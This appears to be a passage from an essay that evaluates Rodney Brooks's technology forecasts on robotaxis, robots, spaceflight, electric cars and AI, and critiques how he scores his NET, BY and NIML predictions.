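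How reliable a machine must be also depends on what happens when it fails. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, another essay from 2017, Brooks observed that AI software had "gotten a pass" on reliability because people naturally compensate for its mistakes. For example, a person can ignore a bad search result, but can't compensate in the same way when a robot drops a patient.

Companies can sometimes provide the help themselves, as robotaxi operators do with remote staff. Suppose a warehouse robot gets stuck on 1% of its 1,000 daily tasks, and a remote worker needs three minutes to fix each problem. That is 30 minutes of help a day, so one person working an eight-hour shift could support 16 robots if they didn't all get stuck at once. The robot might be worth buying even with only two nines of reliability (99%). Brooks's rule is therefore a better guide to when robots can work alone than to when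 they can make money.

### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks reorganised his argument about speed in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He says people get dates badly wrong because they jump between four processes that run at very different speeds.

According to Brooks, research takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, people often rush to work on it, and major refinements come every six months or so. Hype moves fastest, though Brooks gives no timescale for it. In mid-2025 he noticed no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses, but a year later almost every AI advertisement he found was about them.

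Deploying software at scale typically takes twenty years or more, and hardware takes longer. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale fifteen years later. Its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale. Brooks's examples include domestic electricity and shipping containers.

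A laboratory can make rapid progress while most businesses carry on much as before. Somebody who sees improvements every six months during the AI gold rush may wrongly expect factories to change at the same speed.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, so that what once took 20 to 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as had everyone in his examples, and that the question proved his point about people's will to believe.

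Wanting a forecast to be true doesn't make it wrong. Brooks's examples also can't answer the reader's question of whether newer technologies are faster, because he chose technologies that he already knew had been slow. To answer it, researchers would need to choose technologies from different decades without regard to how they turned out, and time them all between the same two milestones. Brooks's milestones vary. He ends the Linux story with Microsoft's adoption in 2012, though by his own account every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years.

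Past cases justify some suspicion of anyone who announces that the old delays no longer apply. But at least one part of the process can be very fast. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Brooks could correctly reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one, but he should then specify which of the two takes twenty years.

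### What Brooks said was not about to happen

In January 2025, Brooks said that "we are not on the verge of" replacing people in white-collar or blue-collar jobs, revolutionizing medicine and the role of doctors, ending coding as a job, having humanoids take over physical work, replacing human drivers worldwide, or replacing scientists with AI programs. He gave no dates except for humanoids, which he said wouldn't take people's jobs for decades. Nearly two years later, none of these replacements has happened, but AI has become far more capable than he led his readers to expect.

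Brooks suggested that LLMs often work mostly by looking up and merging existing answers. Mathematics is the clearest case of progress that this view would not have predicted. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November the company released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

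But proving theorems is only part of a scientist's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Brooks's warning against inferring broad competence from a single performance is still useful here, because a person who could prove a famous conjecture could probably also spot the main result in a set of data.

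Brooks sarcastically gave "Of course it can diagnose diseases like a doctor" as an example of magical thinking about AI. In a study reported in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. So AI can diagnose at least some diseases better than doctors, and Brooks's sarcasm was misplaced. But the cases were simulated, and doctors also have to examine and treat their patients, so the study doesn't show that their role has changed.

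In the same passage, he mocked the idea that AI could program as well as a person. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and Brooks acknowledged in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress. However, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers can evidently produce code much faster than companies can turn it into products people want.

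The same delay appears across the economy. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share hadn't grown. Brooks's claim that white-collar jobs "are not going away" looks weaker. Axios reports in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that, according to the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Their researchers name AI only as a possible cause, and most white-collar workers still have their jobs.

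Brooks was right about most of his list, but partly for the wrong reason. He argued both that LLMs couldn't do what people imagined and that businesses would be slow to use them. The first argument has failed in mathematics, coding and at least some medical diagnosis, so his forecasts about those jobs now depend much more on the second. Slow deployment can protect a job for years or decades, but less securely than a machine's inability to do the work.

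## Brooks's own dated predictions and how he scores them

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts about cars (self-driving, electric and flying), robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He complained that pundits who make wild predictions take no responsibility for being wrong, and he promised to review his own every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

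Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028. "BY 2031" means the event will have happened by then. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before January 1, 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which gives a window. The three tables have 43 rows in total.

Brooks chose his dates by asking how developed each technology already was. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he thought it was "a long, long way off", even if physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If companies had already deployed versions at scale and only had to improve them, it might come fairly soon, unless nobody wanted it.

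By this test electric cars were easy, because carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. The hyperloop, which would send passengers through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, was hard because nobody had worked out how to seal the capsules, or what to do when one got stuck a hundred miles from a station. Brooks labelled it NIML, and marked himself right 26 years early once no company was still working on it. He admitted that his method was fallible, since it would have led him to expect the new internet addresses to be universal by about 2010.

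### How he marks them

Brooks colours each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025, he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like the event he forecast but depend on human help that the companies don't disclose.

Shortly before he published his list of predictions, Brooks tweeted that people first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's navigation used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for combining measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks thought the reply was absurd, and predicted that people would stretch definitions in the same way to claim that his forecasts had already failed.

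Brooks defined flying cars carefully enough to make his prediction about them easy to score. The vehicle had to be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and someone in office clothes had to be able to use it after a few hours of special training. In January 2026, he described a Wall Street Journal reporter who had learned to fly a one-seat electric aircraft. It clearly didn't count, because the reporter needed seven days of training and a flight suit, and the aircraft couldn't drive on roads. But in 2018 Brooks didn't say whether a car that sometimes asks a distant human for advice is "driverless".

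### How the forecasts have turned out

In the same January 2026 review, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

Brooks predicted in 2018 that battery-electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which some people at the time found offensively gloomy. In 2025 their share was under 8.5%. It reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter, but only because buyers were hurrying to claim a tax credit before it ended. Norway's share was 89% in 2024, so the technology wasn't what held Americans back, and Brooks calls electrification a choice that a country makes.

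Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up because progress has been slow. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. By mid-2026, Brooks knew of none that could do even one of these repeatedly. He also predicted that no robot in service before 2028 would carry packages from a van to inside the front door, and he had yet to see a plausible demonstration. The small robots that deliver food don't qualify, because a person loads each one, the customer unloads it, and a remote operator stands by.

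Brooks predicted the first cargo on Mars no earlier than 2026, people no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. SpaceX had been promising cargo by 2022, but none had arrived by the end of 2025. Brooks now doubts that anyone will land there before 2040 or settle there before 2050.

The rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks, who had made no forecast about it. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by January 2026, so the running total grew by about 38% a year for eight years. Under his test, he had classed reusable rockets as easy, which fits this growth, but he usually argues that hardware takes decades to deploy at scale. SpaceX moved this fast partly because it didn't have to wait for customers. It bought about half of the launches itself, mostly to build its Starlink satellite network.

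In July 2026, Brooks retired the long tables and scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived. That left 19 open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Six of the seven were NET ("no earlier than") dates that he marked as right. They covered electric cars, the two kinds of robot, driverless taxis in 50 cities, city districts reserved for driverless cars, and regular orbital flights for paying customers. Whether the orbital forecast was right depends on what "regular" means, since the company Axiom flew paying passengers once a year from 2022 to 2025. Brooks discounts those flights partly because most of the passengers were government astronauts.

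The seventh date was a deadline: Brooks expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026. Blue Origin paused its programme in January, and Virgin Galactic was still building new vehicles. Brooks introduces this result as guaranteeing that he was correct, which does not fit a missed deadline, but he ends by admitting that he was too optimistic.

### What a NET forecast can get wrong

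A NET ("no earlier than") forecast fails only if the event happens before the given date. Of the 18 rows in the self-driving table, 14 have only a NET date, three are NIML ("not in my lifetime") and one is a window. NIML amounts to "NET 2050", so 17 of the 18 would be right if engineers never made further progress.

"NET 2028" would be right if a robot that can help elderly people with all those tasks went on sale in 2028, in 2040, or never.

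Probabilities would tell readers more than Brooks's label does. Two forecasters could both give the robot a 5% chance of arriving before 2028, and his label would fit them equally well even if one gave it a 90% chance of arriving before 2032 and the other gave it 20%. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the robot arrived in 2040, the first forecaster would score 0.81 on the 2032 question and the second would score 0.04.

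In 2018, a reader involved with the forecasting site Metaculus asked Brooks what probabilities his dates represented, and suggested 50%. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before his NET dates. He told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs. The table lists the deadlines from 2021 onwards that he has already marked, and it shows that he was right to worry.

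| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A US rocket carries people into orbit again | 2021 | SpaceX did it in 2020 |
| A second US company does the same | 2022 | Boeing did it in June 2024 |
| A conversational agent that carries long-term context is in use | 2025 | Missed, in Brooks's judgement |
| Suborbital tourist flights run more than once a week | 2026 | Missed |
| A "next big thing" in AI emerges beyond deep learning | 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, in 2023 |

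Five forecasts are a small sample, but all three misses came from expecting too much too soon, which matches Brooks's own verdict. This suggests that his NET dates have done so well partly because an event that arrives late can't prove them wrong.

Brooks calls his forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales "no earlier than" (NET) 2027 wildly optimistic, and says much the same about Mars. Strictly speaking, a NET date can't be too optimistic, because it would still be true if electric cars took until 2060 to reach that share. He seems to treat the dates as limits when he scores them and as rough estimates when he looks back on them. Nearly all of them have held as limits, though several were years too early as estimates.

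Brooks's predictions still served the purpose he had for them in 2018. SpaceX was promising cargo on Mars by 2022, and carmakers were promising self-driving cars by about the same time, so "not before 2026" was a real disagreement, and Brooks was right. His record is good evidence that those promises were inflated, but much weaker evidence that he knows when things will happen.

People with FOBAWTPALSL fear that a technology will arrive early and embarrass those who doubted it. The most revealing test of Brooks's scoring is therefore how he handles an event that seems to arrive early.

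### The robotaxis that came eight years early

Brooks forecast that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025, he granted that Waymo's service in San Francisco already "looks and feels like this". He didn't concede that the forecast was wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

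Eighteen months later, he dropped the objection to remote staff when judging another forecast, that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks wrote that he had meant "really driverless" but would now count services like Waymo's, though not taxis with a safety driver in a front seat. This made the forecast easier to refute, but he was sure it would still prove correct.

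The same rule would weaken the 2032 forecast, because it would remove Brooks's main reason for not counting San Francisco. He doesn't explain why remote help should disqualify a service in one city but not in fifty. He also doesn't reopen the question. He says that nine self-driving forecasts remain unmarked, a count that is correct only if he had already marked this one.

Brooks could still object to where the cars stop. He took two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and found that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. The year before, it had sometimes stopped half a block away in the rain. This falls short of his 2018 standard, which was what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. But his 2018 table also described a more primitive service, with marked stops like those for buses, and Waymo is far closer to Uber than to that. Half a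 block is a small shortfall to weigh against eight years. By the rule he adopted in July 2026, Brooks should mark the forecast as too pessimistic.

He has another possible defence, which he doesn't use here. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "about viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. In January 2026 he put Waymo's annual revenues at about $350 million but regarded its profitability as an open question. To use this defence, he would have to say how much profit Waymo must make before its taxis count.

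### How much help the cars get

Brooks cares about remote staff partly because driverless taxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and every person who helps the cars reduces that saving.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo therefore keeps most of the saving from not having a driver in each car. It also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and Brooks notes that it pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

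The same figures provide a rough check on how often the cars need help. In 2025 Brooks cited reports of one intervention every one to two miles. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, and 70 agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. At the reported rate, each agent would have received a new request every 11 to 21 seconds. Either most requests take only moments or the cars need help less often than those reports suggested. Brooks's later estimate of "every few miles" is easier to believe.

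Nobody outside the self-driving companies can establish how often their remote staff intervene. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in 2026 that all seven companies it asked had refused to say. It also found that half of Waymo's remote workforce was overseas.

People also disagree about whether the helpers are driving. Waymo says they only offer advice, which the car can reject, and the newsletter Changing Lanes compares them to air traffic controllers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Markey's office describes a case that supports Koopman, in which a Waymo acted on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

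A small remote staff is also enough only if the cars don't all need help at once. Many did during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Brooks is right that relying on remote staff falls short of the full autonomy people expected in 2018. But by February 2026 passengers were already taking more than 400,000 Waymo rides a week, with help from a few dozen people at a time.

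### Fifty cities by 2028

Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected even in mid-2026. It served five US cities at the start of the year, and in July he expected it to reach ten by the end. He couldn't see that number then growing fivefold in 2027. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it was in 14 cities by September 2, although *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) had already reported 15 in August. In October, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). Late that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it was expanding across five areas.

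Waymo, now in 14 cities, would need about three and a half times as many by the end of 2027 to reach the 50 that would prove Brooks wrong, rather than the five times he had in mind. It added nine cities in the first eight months of 2026, and at that pace it would have about 32 by the deadline. Expansion has also had setbacks. In May the company took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco. Brooks will probably be right about the 50 cities, but he declared the result eighteen months before the deadline, using an estimate of Waymo's growth that was out of date within weeks.

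Brooks's records also contain a small discrepancy. A copy of the 2018 post stored in April 2024 predicts the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops no earlier than 2022. The 2025 and 2026 scorecards give the date as no earlier than 2021, although Brooks says there that he has never changed the original columns. The 2021 date is safer for him, because a service that opened during 2021 would have refuted only the 2022 version. The difference doesn't affect his scoring, since he denies that any truly driverless service existed even in 2023. A copying mistake seems more likely than a quiet revision, but Brooks should correct it because he publishes his forecasts so that others can check them.

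### Were LLMs the "next big thing"?

Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts LLMs as that thing. ChatGPT became a public sensation in 2023, and the key paper behind it, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs.

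The difficulty is that LLMs are deep learning. Brooks himself explains that they use the same sort of networks with many more layers, so on a literal reading, the next big thing after deep learning was a larger and better use of deep learning.

A reader raised this problem within days of the original post. Brooks addresses him as "Yann", possibly the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, though the exchange gives no surname. The reader wrote that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away" and compared it to the heat engine, which outlived the steam engine. He suggested that Brooks write "supervised learning" instead, meaning learning from examples labeled with the right answers.

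Brooks replied that he had expected the hype bubble around deep learning to burst, not deep learning itself to disappear. He thought a new "poster child" for the power of AI would replace it, one that graduate school applicants would mention more often.

This reply helps him a good deal, because he made it years before ChatGPT. He was right that there would be a new poster child, which turned out to be LLMs, but wrong that the new bubble would form around "something different". Enthusiasm for deep learning grew into enthusiasm for LLMs without collapsing first. Yann's wording would have been more accurate, since LLMs learn most of what they know from ordinary text, without people labeling the answers.

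### The forecasts for 2026 to 2035

With few of the original dates left to mark, Brooks has added five forecasts for the ten years to January 1, 2036. He published them on his blog in 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly, mainly for work on materials and physics, and won't be general-purpose machines.
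- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the key measure will be how often humans intervene.
- Humanoids' hands will remain far worse than people's, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe to be near unless engineers find new mechanical designs.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons much richer than the simple kind, developed by 1960, that today's networks use, but no clear winner will emerge.
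- The LLMs that people can use without annoyance or danger will be able to show which data led to which outputs, and companies will surround them with mechanisms to keep them under control.

Most of these predictions are about what will happen rather than when, so slow progress won't automatically prove Brooks right. If Tesla comes to dominate American robotaxis, he will be wrong, because he wrote of Waymo and Zoox that "No one else matters". Other predictions will be hard to score. He calls the hands of future humanoids "pathetic", a word vague enough that he could easily dispute the result in 2036. He also expects intervention rates to determine whether robotaxi companies make money, but he can't check those rates as long as the companies keep them secret.
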